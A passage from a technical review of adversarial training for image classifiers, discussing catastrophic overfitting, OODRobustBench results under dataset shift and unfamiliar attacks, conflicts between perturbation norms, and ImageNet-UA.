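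Pan discusses the new method's weaknesses more openly than most. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. With resets, none did, but four successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. The results are also sensitive to the threshold that triggers a reset. In one run, raising it from 8 to 10 points lowered the final accuracy from 50.6% to 7.9%, because the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated. Resets don't rescue plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. Pan also chose the penalty strengths separately for each dataset, so some of the small lead over LIET may come from tuning.

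Other explanations of the collapse remain possible. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern. In this comparison, the one-step change is the trigger. The idea is close to label leaking, and it could be true alongside the other two accounts, since a network that identifies the label from the attack would also have a highly curved loss and a low training loss.

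### Whether any of this matters on ImageNet

Pan and Yao's benchmark and Pan's later experiments stop at Tiny-ImageNet. For full ImageNet, the most direct evidence still comes from runs by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who trained a ResNet-50 using Wong and colleagues' 12-hour schedule. The table gives robust accuracy under 50-step PGD.

| Budget | Plain FGSM | Random start | GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
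| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.4% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% | 30.5% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% | 20.3% |

At 4/255, the usual perturbation budget for ImageNet, even plain FGSM didn't collapse, so a remedy had no collapse to prevent. The small-image benchmarks use 8/255, where collapse is a constant risk. At 6/255 on ImageNet, FGSM with a random start failed after about three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the opposite of what happens on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs, so that reversal may be due to chance.

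These runs lasted only 15 epochs. A longer one-step run could still collapse at 4/255, so Xie and colleagues stopped theirs early. Even when one-step training succeeds, it loses some robustness. At the same perturbation budget, the two-step ResNet-50 of Shafahi and colleagues was nearly six points more robust than one trained with plain FGSM, although it trained for much longer. Finishing with a stronger attack, as AdvXL does, recovers some of that loss.

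## Whether robustness survives a change in the images

If protection ends near the training images, robustness should fall much more than accuracy on images from a new source. Alhamoud and colleagues found this on images from a hospital not used in training, though their networks had trained on several domains, which may have helped. Most robust networks train on a single dataset. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested hundreds of these and seems to provide the broadest evidence so far on what happens to robust accuracy when the images change.

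### How the benchmark works

Li and colleagues assembled 706 networks. Of these, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, 239 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks, and 56 on ImageNet with ℓ∞ attacks, all at the usual budgets. The other 15 were trained against other kinds of attack or against image corruptions. The team trained 519 of the networks itself and took the other 187 from RobustBench and other published work.

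The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts, and each network faces 19 of them. Fifteen are the corruptions from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, each at five levels of severity. The other four are natural shifts, which are test sets of real pictures from other sources. CIFAR-10 networks face CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 (both new samples), CINIC-10, and CIFAR10-R, which uses artistic renditions from ImageNet-R for the eight CIFAR-10 classes that have a match there. ImageNet networks face ImageNet-V2 (a new sample), ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds.

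On every test set, an attacker alters the shifted images within the budget used to train the network. AutoAttack would have taken too long for about 60,000 evaluations, so Li and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On unshifted images, robust accuracy under the two attacks differed by 0.16 points on average. For ten networks checked on corrupted images, MM5 overstated robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the choice of attack hardly affects the results.

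The score for dataset shift is

½ × (average over the 4 natural test sets) + ½ × (average over the 75 corrupted test sets).

Each natural test set therefore counts for an eighth of the score, and each type of corruption for only a thirtieth.

### How much robustness the networks lost

On average, dataset shift lowered robust accuracy by 18 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 networks trained with ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained with ℓ2 attacks and 27 points for the ImageNet networks.

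The leading CIFAR-10 network at the time was the 2023 WideResNet with 267 million weights that Bartoldson and colleagues later beat with a smaller one. Under MM5, its robust accuracy fell from 70.76% on the original test images to 44.49% on shifted ones. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 93.25% to 76.04%, which lowers robust accuracy because a network can't withstand an attack on an image it already gets wrong. To separate the two losses, the table shows robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy for five networks. This ratio is the share of correctly classified images that stay correctly classified under attack.

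| Network | Clean accuracy, original → shifted | Robust accuracy, original → shifted | Correct images that withstand the attack, original → shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading WideResNet, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.3% → 76.0% | 70.8% → 44.5% | 76% → 59% |
| Leading WideResNet, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 95.5% → 80.0% | 85.0% → 60.8% | 89% → 76% |
| One-step ResNet, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 83.3% → 65.0% | 43.3% → 25.4% | 52% → 39% |
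| Swin-L, ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 78.9% → 45.8% | 59.8% → 23.6% | 76% → 51% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 78.0% → 44.7% | 58.8% → 23.4% | 75% → 52% |

If the first network had still protected 76% of the images it classified correctly, its robust accuracy would have fallen only to about 58%. So ordinary mistakes account for roughly half of its 26-point loss. The other half comes from images that it still recognises but that an attacker can now make it misclassify, which fit Zhang and colleagues' definition of blind spots. For the two ImageNet networks, ordinary mistakes account for about 70% of the loss.

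These figures show protection carrying over in part, which doesn't fit the strongest claim of either side, that it stops at the training data or that it carries over fully. In four of the five cases, more than half of the correctly classified images still withstand the attack, but the values in the last column fall by 13 to 25 points. The averages combine very mild shifts with severe ones.

Li and colleagues note that more robust networks lose more percentage points of robust accuracy when the images change, and they describe progress on the standard test as bringing diminishing returns under shift. But the top ℓ∞ network in their CIFAR-10 ranking, a WideResNet, kept a larger share of its robust accuracy (63%) than the bottom one, the one-step network from Wong and colleagues (59%).

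### The worst shifts

The loss of robust accuracy depends on how the images change. Brighter images lowered it by only a few points for a typical CIFAR-10 network. At the other extreme, the ℓ∞ networks lost an average of 38 points on CIFAR10-R, 32 under reduced contrast and 30 under fog. Kireev and colleagues found that fog and reduced contrast are also the corruptions on which adversarial training lowers plain accuracy.

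Every network had close to zero robust accuracy on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. Based on the trend across networks, the most robust ImageNet network in the study would have less than 1% robust accuracy on them.

Noise was usually among the milder shifts, with an average loss of 9 points under Gaussian noise. But one network, trained with a method by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, lost 46 points, falling from 61% to about 15%. It also lost 43 points under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise. It ranked 22nd on the original images and 57th when dataset and threat shifts were included.

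The method itself is probably not the cause, since only one of four implementations had this problem, and a network trained with the same method against ℓ2 attacks behaved normally. Some transformers and some networks trained with heavy image editing had a milder version of the problem. Li and colleagues didn't find the cause. Neither the network's clean accuracy nor its AutoAttack score revealed the problem, which is a good reason to test robustness on noisy images before relying on a network.

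### A straight line between the two scores

For most shifts, a network's robust accuracy on the original images predicts its robust accuracy on the shifted ones very well. Li and colleagues plotted one against the other for each shift and fitted a straight line:

robust accuracy on shifted images = slope × robust accuracy on original images + intercept.

R² measures how much of the variation between networks such a line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks, it was 0.99 on natural shifts and 0.98 on corruptions. The slope of the natural-shift line is 0.64, so a network that scores 10 points higher than another on the standard test typically scores 6.4 points higher on naturally shifted images.

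The one-step network falls almost exactly on the trend. The lines predict that a network scoring 43.3% would score 25.8% under dataset shift, and it scored 25.4%. One network is too little evidence to be sure, but this result doesn't suggest that robustness from a weak training attack is more fragile when the images change.

Adversarial training also makes plain accuracy easier to predict when the images change. Earlier measurements of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks found an R² of zero between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under Gaussian noise. For the adversarially trained networks, the R² was 0.84. This is likely because noise lowers the accuracy of ordinary networks by widely differing amounts, and adversarial training reduces the drop for all of them.

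Such a simple rule would be useful, because it is usually hard to predict how a model will perform on new data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten prediction methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted test sets. The methods work on some shifts, such as artificial corruptions, but none is dependable across the range of real shifts.

For some shifts, the fit may look better than it is because many of the networks are alike. Li's group trained its 519 networks across 20 designs with four closely related recipes, all variants of PGD training or TRADES. When the group kept only published ℓ2 networks, R² for robust accuracy under Gaussian noise dropped from 0.94 to 0.45. For dataset shift as a whole, R² was 0.98 with all the ℓ2 networks and 0.99 with only the published ones.

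### Extending the line to perfect robustness

Li and colleagues then asked what the trend implies for a future network with 100% robust accuracy on the original images. For CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, the lines give

natural shifts: 0.64 × 100 − 6.30 = 57.7%

corruptions: 0.79 × 100 − 4.16 = 74.8%.

The reported ceiling of 66% is an average. The ceiling is 71% for the ℓ2 networks and only 43% for ImageNet, where the combined line has a slope of 0.49. The paper concludes that robustness under dataset shift needs new methods, because continuing to improve today's won't be enough.

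As with the 90% ceiling of Bartoldson and colleagues, the prediction for moderate improvements is much more reliable than the endpoint. The most robust networks in the study reached 71% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet, so the lines extend 29 and 40 points past the last measurement. For the current leaderboard network, with 73.71%, the prediction is about 47% under dataset shift, which is probably about right because 73.71% is only slightly above the measured range.

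The ceiling also depends on which test sets go into the average. CIFAR10-R has a slope of only 0.25, and without it the CIFAR-10 ceiling would be about 72%. ImageNet-A has a slope of 0.023, so even large gains on the standard test would barely help there. Leaving out ImageNet-A would raise the ImageNet ceiling from 43% to about 49%.

A more basic problem is the assumption that the relation stays linear. Percentages can't exceed 100, so a curve relating two of them often bends near the top. Li and colleagues fitted a line to the raw percentages, whereas Miller and colleagues, who had earlier studied the same relation for ordinary networks, transformed the percentages first. On the transformed scale, 100% is infinitely far away, so any rising line approaches 100% on both kinds of image and implies no lower ceiling.

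Comparing the natural-shift line for CIFAR-10 with a second curve shows how much this matters. The second curve is straight in the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and meets the line at 40% and 70% accuracy on the original images.

| Robust accuracy on original images | Shifted, straight line | Shifted, log-odds curve |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19% | 19% |
| 55% | 29% | 28% |
| 70% | 39% | 39% |
| 90% | 51% | 64% |
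| 99% | 57% | 92% |

The two differ by about one point in the middle of the range, where most networks lie, and by 35 points near the top. The data so far slightly favour the pessimists, since the four most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the study all fall 0.6 to 1.0 points below the straight line, whereas an upward bend would put them above it. On ImageNet, the leading networks are on the line or just above it.

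### Size, data and architecture

A line fitted to existing methods may not hold for new ones, so Li and colleagues looked for exceptions. They adapted effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues had introduced for ordinary accuracy. Their version is a network's robust accuracy on shifted images minus the robust accuracy that the line predicts from its result on the original images. A positive value means that the network is more robust on the shifted images than others that are equally robust on the original ones.

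The table shows the effect of size and architecture. None of its ImageNet networks used extra training images, as far as the comparison shows, so the differences between them come mostly from design.

| Network | Weights | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, shifted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 36 million | 60.9% | 38.5% | +0.4 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 415 million | 64.8% | 41.4% | +0.4 |
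| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 26 million | 32.0% | 9.2% | −0.5 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 60 million | 43.6% | 14.1% | −1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S (modified), ImageNet | 50 million | 52.7% | 19.4% | −0.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L (modified), ImageNet | 198 million | 57.8% | 23.1% | +0.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 89 million | 56.0% | 21.7% | +0.3 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 88 million | 56.3% | 21.5% | −0.1 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 87 million | 45.9% | 18.0% | +1.5 |

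Li and colleagues report that larger models have better effective robustness under dataset shift, which is true on average but not for every architecture. Increasing size improved effective robustness for the ConvNeXt, made no difference for the WideResNet and reduced it for the ResNet. In all three families, bigger networks were still more robust on shifted images in absolute terms, because they were more robust on the original images.

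Convolutional networks don't seem to be at a disadvantage when the images change. The ViT is the furthest above the line, but it scores ten points below ConvNeXt-B on the original images and almost four points below it on the shifted ones. The ResNet, an older convolutional design, does badly on both counts.

Extra training images also raised effective robustness, but by a couple of points at most. Real images had no clear advantage over generated ones, which is encouraging for methods that rely on diffusion models. Stronger editing of the training images had mixed effects. On a WideResNet, a popular scheme called AutoAugment raised robust accuracy from 52.4% to 55.1% on the original images but only from 31.6% to 32.2% on shifted ones, about a third of the gain that the line predicts.

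Among training methods, the best result under dataset shift came from a penalty designed to protect against unfamiliar attacks. It put a network 1.5 points above the line, although the network's clean accuracy was only 73%. None of these changes moved a network far enough to alter the forecast. The lack of a real exception among hundreds of networks supports the line better than its fit does. But all these methods train on one dataset and attack its images within one small budget, so a method that uses different data or a different budget could behave differently.

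### Networks trained on web images

AdvXL differs in that its largest networks trained on more than a billion web images. For AdvXL's robust accuracy of 71.0%, the ImageNet line predicts about 29% under dataset shift. There seem to be no published results on this benchmark to compare with that prediction.

A higher score would also be hard to interpret. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web collections already contain blurred pictures and compression artefacts, so most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are familiar to models trained on them. Such models now score close to the maximum on the older tests, and it is unclear whether they generalise better or were just trained on similar distortions. The *LAION-C* benchmark therefore uses six new kinds of distortion. The same doubt applies to natural shifts, since the web is full of cartoons and paintings. This hardly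 matters to someone who only needs a network that works, for whom wide coverage in the training data is a good solution, but it bears on whether protection reaches beyond that data.

### Accuracy when nobody attacks

The benchmark also measures clean accuracy on shifted images, and here adversarial training looks less useful. Of the leading ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR-10, the best scored 79.1%. A network built to handle corruptions scored 83.5%, and one from Kireev and colleagues scored 80.4%. These two networks have almost no robust accuracy at the usual budget (1.0% and 0.2% on the original images), so the choice between them and an adversarially trained network depends on whether the main risk is an attacker or a change of conditions.

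Robust ImageNet networks lose much of their accuracy under the four natural shifts even without an attack. The trend across networks predicts that a network with 79% clean accuracy on the original test images will have about 36% on the shifted ones. Extending the trend lines to 100% accuracy on the original images gives a combined ceiling of about two thirds for clean accuracy, compared with 43% for robust accuracy. Some of the drop occurs because the shifted test sets are harder for any network, but the benchmark has no matching ordinary ImageNet networks from which to estimate how much.

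### Scale and masks in ordinary networks

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied how far scale alone makes networks resistant to visible changes by testing 36 well-known vision models, trained in the ordinary way on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six groups of changes: random shifts in colour, contrast and brightness; two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the picture; inserted objects; the ImageNet-C corruptions; and the ImageNet-R renditions. They call all six groups attacks, but none uses gradients, and most are closer to dataset shift as this report uses the term. They measured the share of a model's correctly classified images that it got wrong after the change.

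Taken alone, ten times as many training images lowered this failure rate by 3.2 points, and ten times as many weights lowered it by 13.4 points. Models with more weights usually train on more images, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both together:

failure rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(weights).

By this formula, making the dataset about 18,000 times larger, the full range from smallest to largest, lowers the failure rate by only 2 points if the model stays the same size. Data quality partly explains this. The largest version of DINOv2, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, while models trained on about 155 times as many web images did slightly worse.

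AdvXL's results suggest the opposite, since more varied images helped and a larger model trained on the same images hardly did. But the two studies measure different things, and Zimmerli and colleagues say their study should be repeated with gradient attacks. Training on more data may help a network handle unusual images without making it more resistant to attacks.

Three ResNet-50s, fine-tuned on ImageNet with geometric patterns laid over half of the images, learned to cope with patterns of other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not with colours they hadn't trained on. In a comparison on ten easy classes, six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every pattern strength. The first of the three networks came close to human accuracy, while an unmodified ResNet-50 did badly even with faint patterns. Under the strongest patterns, the best models still misclassified about 13% of the images that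 people got right.

Zimmerli and colleagues call this adversarial fine-tuning, but it used patterns fixed in advance instead of searching for the worst one, so we can infer little from it about PGD training. It does support Zhang and colleagues' objection to adding altered copies to the training data. A network can generalise well to the kinds of variation it was shown and still fail on one that nobody thought to include.

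So far, proofs of robustness to specific image changes also work mostly for small changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a program that tries to prove that a network's answer stays the same under changes such as shearing (slanting) the image. For an ordinarily trained classifier, it succeeded on 76 of 100 images with a small amount of shear, but on only 4 when the amount doubled. The program stopped after 20 minutes per image, so the network may be robust on some of the images for which no proof was found.

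### The same networks under unfamiliar attacks

The second half of *OODRobustBench* keeps the original images and changes the attack. Two of its six attacks use the familiar limit, one with a larger budget and one with a different norm. ReColor changes colours across the picture, and StAdv moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. PPGD and LPA limit the change by LPIPS, which compares two pictures by a network's internal features and is meant to reflect how different they look to people.

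On average, robust accuracy fell by 18 points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks, 42 for the ℓ2 networks and 22 for the ImageNet networks. The 42-point drop is less alarming than it looks, because the unfamiliar attacks on the ℓ2 networks were much stronger relative to their training. One attack doubled the training budget of 0.5, and the other allowed ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, which can far exceed that budget when measured in ℓ2 distance.

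The 18 is an average of very different results. The table gives predictions from the fitted lines for a typical CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ network with 50% robust accuracy under the attack used in its training.

| New attack | Robust accuracy | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 | 61% | 0.74 |
| ReColor | about 62% | 0.83 |
| ℓ∞ changes up to 12/255 | 31% | 0.98 |
| PPGD | 7% | 0.29 |
| StAdv | 6% | 0.10 |
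| LPA | 1% | 0.02 |

Such a network resists the first two attacks better than it resists the training attack, but it has almost no defence against the last three. Robustness on the standard test also barely predicts which network will do best against those three.

Li and colleagues also extend these lines to 100%, and get ceilings of 52% for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks, 35% for the ℓ2 networks and 52% for ImageNet. These ceilings are less trustworthy than those for dataset shift, because the CIFAR-10 line for ReColor rises above 100%, an impossible value, before it reaches the end, and the lines for PPGD, StAdv and LPA barely fit the data.

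Some networks have also departed widely from the trend. Two CIFAR-10 networks had nearly the same robust accuracy under the training attack, 53.5% and 53.8%. The first, trained with plain PGD, averaged 27.9% across the six new attacks. The second, which also had a final layer that compares an image with each class by direction alone, averaged 46.2%, 16 points above the trend line. Larger networks, by contrast, fell further below the line in all three families tested. The 46.2% score needs a stronger check, since AutoAttack covers only changes limited by a norm and can't confirm results for the other four attacks.

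## Whether robustness survives a change in the attack

In *OODRobustBench*, some unfamiliar attacks did no extra harm to the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks, while others broke them almost completely. This is partly because adversarial training pushes a network's decision boundary away from the changes that the threat model allows, but nothing in the training keeps it away from other changes.

### Why protection under one norm can miss another

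An image with only two pixel values can be plotted as a point on a plane. An ℓ∞ limit of 1 lets an attacker move it anywhere in a square that extends 1 unit to each side. An ℓ1 limit of 1.5, which caps the sum of the two changes, gives a diamond with tips 1.5 units away. Each shape includes points that the other doesn't. A vertical decision boundary 1.2 units to the right of the image misses the square but cuts off a tip of the diamond, so only the ℓ1 attacker can cross it. A diagonal boundary where the two changes add up to 1.7 misses the diamond but cuts off a corner of the square, so only the ℓ∞ attacker can cross it.

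In two dimensions, the boundary can usually avoid both shapes. With thousands of inputs, the shapes differ much more. An attacker reaches a corner of the square by changing every input slightly, and a tip of the diamond by putting the entire allowed change into one input. The network may need to rely on different features to resist each attack.

Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that this conflict can be total. Their artificial problem has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong input usually equals y. The other d inputs are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d and α is a constant. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is only 0.02. But the weak inputs of a positive example sum to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum gives the right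 class 97.7% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each input by 2η, or 0.04, can move that sum from 200 to −200 but barely affects the strong input. An ℓ1 attacker who can change the inputs by a total of 2 can turn the strong input from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, so none does better than always giving the same answer.

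An example whose strong input points to the positive class and whose weak inputs point to the negative one could be a positive example after the ℓ∞ attack or a negative example after the ℓ1 attack. The two attacks produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so a classifier that gets one case right gets the other wrong.

They also proved a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts of the image. Both proofs concern data far simpler than photographs, so they show that a conflict can occur but not that it must occur for real images.

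The conflict was much milder on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh trained WideResNets with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 or an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8. Against the attack used in its own training, the ℓ∞ network had 71.0% robust accuracy and the ℓ1 network had 66.2%. When the attacker could choose the more effective attack for each image, the ℓ∞ network fell to 16.4% and the ℓ1 network to 53.1%. A third network, trained on whichever attack raised its loss more, reached 61.1%. Without any conflict, the best possible figure would have been 66.2%, so the conflict lowered robust accuracy by about five points. Most images withstood either all the attacks or none of them, which suggests that some images are easier to protect.

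Results were worse on MNIST, usually the easy case. A network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together seemed robust until Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that use no gradients, which cut its accuracy to about 50%. The gradient attacks had failed because digit networks learn to threshold dark pixels. An ℓ1 attack is allowed to change a few pixels enough to cross the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so gradient attacks can't detect that this would work. Training on PGD-style attacks had therefore led to gradient masking, which researchers had mostly associated with weaker one-step attacks.

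An attacker can also mix methods. Tramèr and Boneh split the attacker's budget, using part to rotate and shift the image and the rest for ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on both kinds of attack kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to pick one, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine them. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes helped the attacker much less, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

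### A small change to the first layer

Network design also affects how much protection carries over between norms. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) studied the "stem", the part of a network that first processes the image. The usual ConvNeXt stem cuts the image into separate blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. They replaced it with two small convolutional layers that have overlapping filters and each halve the resolution. In ConvNeXt-T, the smallest version, the number of weights stayed at about 28.6 million.

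Every network was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, with a radius of 4/255 and two attack steps. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, first with the usual stem and then with the convolutional one. Each row adds to the recipe in the row above.

| Training recipe for ConvNeXt-T | ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 (trained) | ℓ2 limit of 2 (unseen) | ℓ1 limit of 75 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 37.1% → 37.6% | 28.9% → 40.2% | 8.8% → 18.6% |
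| Start from an ordinary trained network | 41.6% → 42.2% | 42.4% → 42.4% | 18.9% → 19.7% |
| Add heavy editing of training images | 46.5% → 47.5% | 38.1% → 47.8% | 14.9% → 24.6% |
| Train for 300 epochs | 48.6% → 49.5% | 38.0% → 48.4% | 14.9% → 24.5% |

With the full recipe, the new stem raised robustness by less than a point under ℓ∞, the norm used in training, and by about ten points under each unseen norm. A developer who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would probably have dismissed the change as minor.

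In the second row, however, the networks started from ordinary trained weights, and the stem made almost no difference when they saw only lightly edited images. Heavy editing made the usual design more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but less robust to the other two, while the version with the convolutional stem improved on all three. In that recipe, the stem seems to prevent a loss of transfer to other attacks more than it adds protection.

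The benefit was also small in a larger network, ConvNeXt-B. After 50 epochs, the convolutional stem raised ℓ2 robustness from 48.5% to 50.1% and ℓ1 robustness from 23.7% to 24.8%. Singh and colleagues trained only the version with the convolutional stem for longer, so it is unclear whether a long run would widen the gap. Another group's ConvNeXt-B with the usual stem, trained for 300 epochs, had 44.7% ℓ2 and 21.2% ℓ1 robustness, compared with 49.4% and 23.6% for the best ℓ∞ network in Singh and colleagues' study. Other differences between the two recipes could explain these gaps.

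Vision transformers also benefited from a convolutional stem, and their robustness transferred better between norms than that of ConvNeXts. With convolutional stems and 250 epochs of training, ViT-B was 1.5 points behind ConvNeXt-B under ℓ∞ attacks but 7 points ahead under ℓ2 and 9 points ahead under ℓ1. AdvXL's largest network, which also gained under both unseen norms, is a transformer. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps.

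### ImageNet-UA: attacks without a pixel limit

Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within any norm bound. Advertisers, for example, have altered the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test for this situation, ImageNet-UA. A 2023 revision by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the test around a larger set of attacks. Developers may train on anything except the test attacks, and they must let the attacker compute gradients through the network.

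The revised version has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and uses eight for its main score:

- Wood lays rings like those in a plank over the picture.
- Snow adds flakes of varying brightness.
- Gabor adds striped noise.
- Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons.
- Glitch greys the picture and shifts its colours sideways in horizontal bands.
- Pixel makes parts of the picture blocky.
- Elastic bends it.
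- JPEG alters the compressed form of the picture instead of its pixels.

Each attack is a small drawing program A that takes an image x and a list of settings δ and returns the altered image A(x, δ). The attacker looks for the settings that raise the loss most:

max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, A(x, δ), y).

This is the same search as in PGD, except that the limit applies to the settings rather than the pixels. In the Wood attack, the settings control the waves that form the rings, and the program adjusts them 80 times using gradients backpropagated through both the network and the drawing step. A modest change in settings can alter many pixels by far more than 4/255.

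Searching for the attack settings, instead of choosing them at random, cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 55.2% to 1.6%. People had little trouble with the attacked images. In a study with four raters per image, the majority chose the right class for 91.2% of attacked images, compared with 95.4% of clean ones. The Glitch attack was the main exception, at 80.2%.

The score, UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy), is the plain average of accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. The table compares several networks. The ℓ∞ column gives accuracy under 50-step PGD at 4/255, and the last four columns give accuracy under four of the eight attacks.

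| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | UA2 | JPEG | Snow | Elastic | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L, ordinary training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 14.2% | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| ViT-B, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 30.2% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% |
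| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 15.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training helps against attacks not used in training, since both versions raised the ResNet-50's score several times over. But all the scores are low, and the gains vary by attack. ConvNeXt-B withstands the Snow attack on 30% of the images but the Kaleidoscope attack on only 2.5%.

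Large networks without adversarial training did surprisingly well. DINOv2 has the highest score in the table, and ConvNeXt-V2-L, which has no ℓ∞ robustness, comes within about three points of the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B. But ConvNeXt-V2-L is also larger and was pretrained on more images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

DINOv2's lead may not be real, though. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced plain PGD with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack, its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 15.3% to zero, even at half the budget. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost only about five points under the same stronger attack at 4/255. Plain PGD was evidently missing adversarial examples for DINOv2. The eight attacks behind the UA2 score use the same kind of search, so they may be missing some too. DINOv2 leads the adversarially trained ViT-B by only 1.9 points, so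 a stronger search could easily reverse the order.

### Choosing the norm and the budget

ℓ2 training gave better coverage than ℓ∞ training on ImageNet. Among ResNet-50s with a clean accuracy of about 63%, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 12.2% after ℓ2 training and 7.9% after ℓ∞ training. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training was also ahead with the original images, but the two scored about the same (51.2% and 51.5%) when the networks trained on 50 million generated images. More data raised both scores, so thin data may explain part of the difference between norms.

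Training with a larger ℓ∞ budget can make a network less robust to unfamiliar attacks. The 2019 version of the test used a different score, which compares a network's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy that adversarial training against that attack could reach. A score of 100 means the two are equal. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes and averaged the score over six unfamiliar attacks. As the ℓ∞ budget rose from 4/255 to 32/255, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average against the unfamiliar ones fell from 42.3 to 31.8. The network with the largest budget had apparently specialised in ℓ∞ changes. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 was close to the best value for unfamiliar attacks in that experiment.

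### Attempts to widen the coverage

A network can be trained on more attacks to broaden its protection, but each added attack takes more computation, and the list is never complete. Kang and colleagues trained a network on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together, which took twice the compute of ℓ2 training alone and raised the average score against unfamiliar attacks from 50.7 to 50.9.

*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) reduced the compute by drawing one attack at random for each training step instead of running all of them. The full method also trains a second network to generate useful noise. On the CIFAR-10 version of the unforeseen-attack test, Kaufmann and colleagues measured 51.1% for the full method and 39.8% for ℓ∞ training, and the full method also had higher clean accuracy. It still needs a list of attacks to train on, and Kaufmann and colleagues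 left the ImageNet version for later work.

Using an idea from research on dataset shift, Ibrahim and colleagues treat each training attack as a separate domain and penalise differences between the network's losses on them. The network then can't make up for a high loss on the hardest attack with low losses on the others. However, it may lose some robustness to the easier attacks, and training still has to run several attacks.

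Perceptual adversarial training, by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, replaces the norm with a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, which is computed from a network's internal features. A single limit on this distance can cover recolouring, bending and noise. The approach depends on how well the distance matches human vision. The attack also has to run images through both the network that measures the distance and the network being trained.

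Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) propose variation regularisation, a penalty that grows when the allowed changes to an image spread its high-level features far apart. The theory is that a network whose features barely move under known attacks will also be steadier under others. The penalty can be added to any of the methods above.

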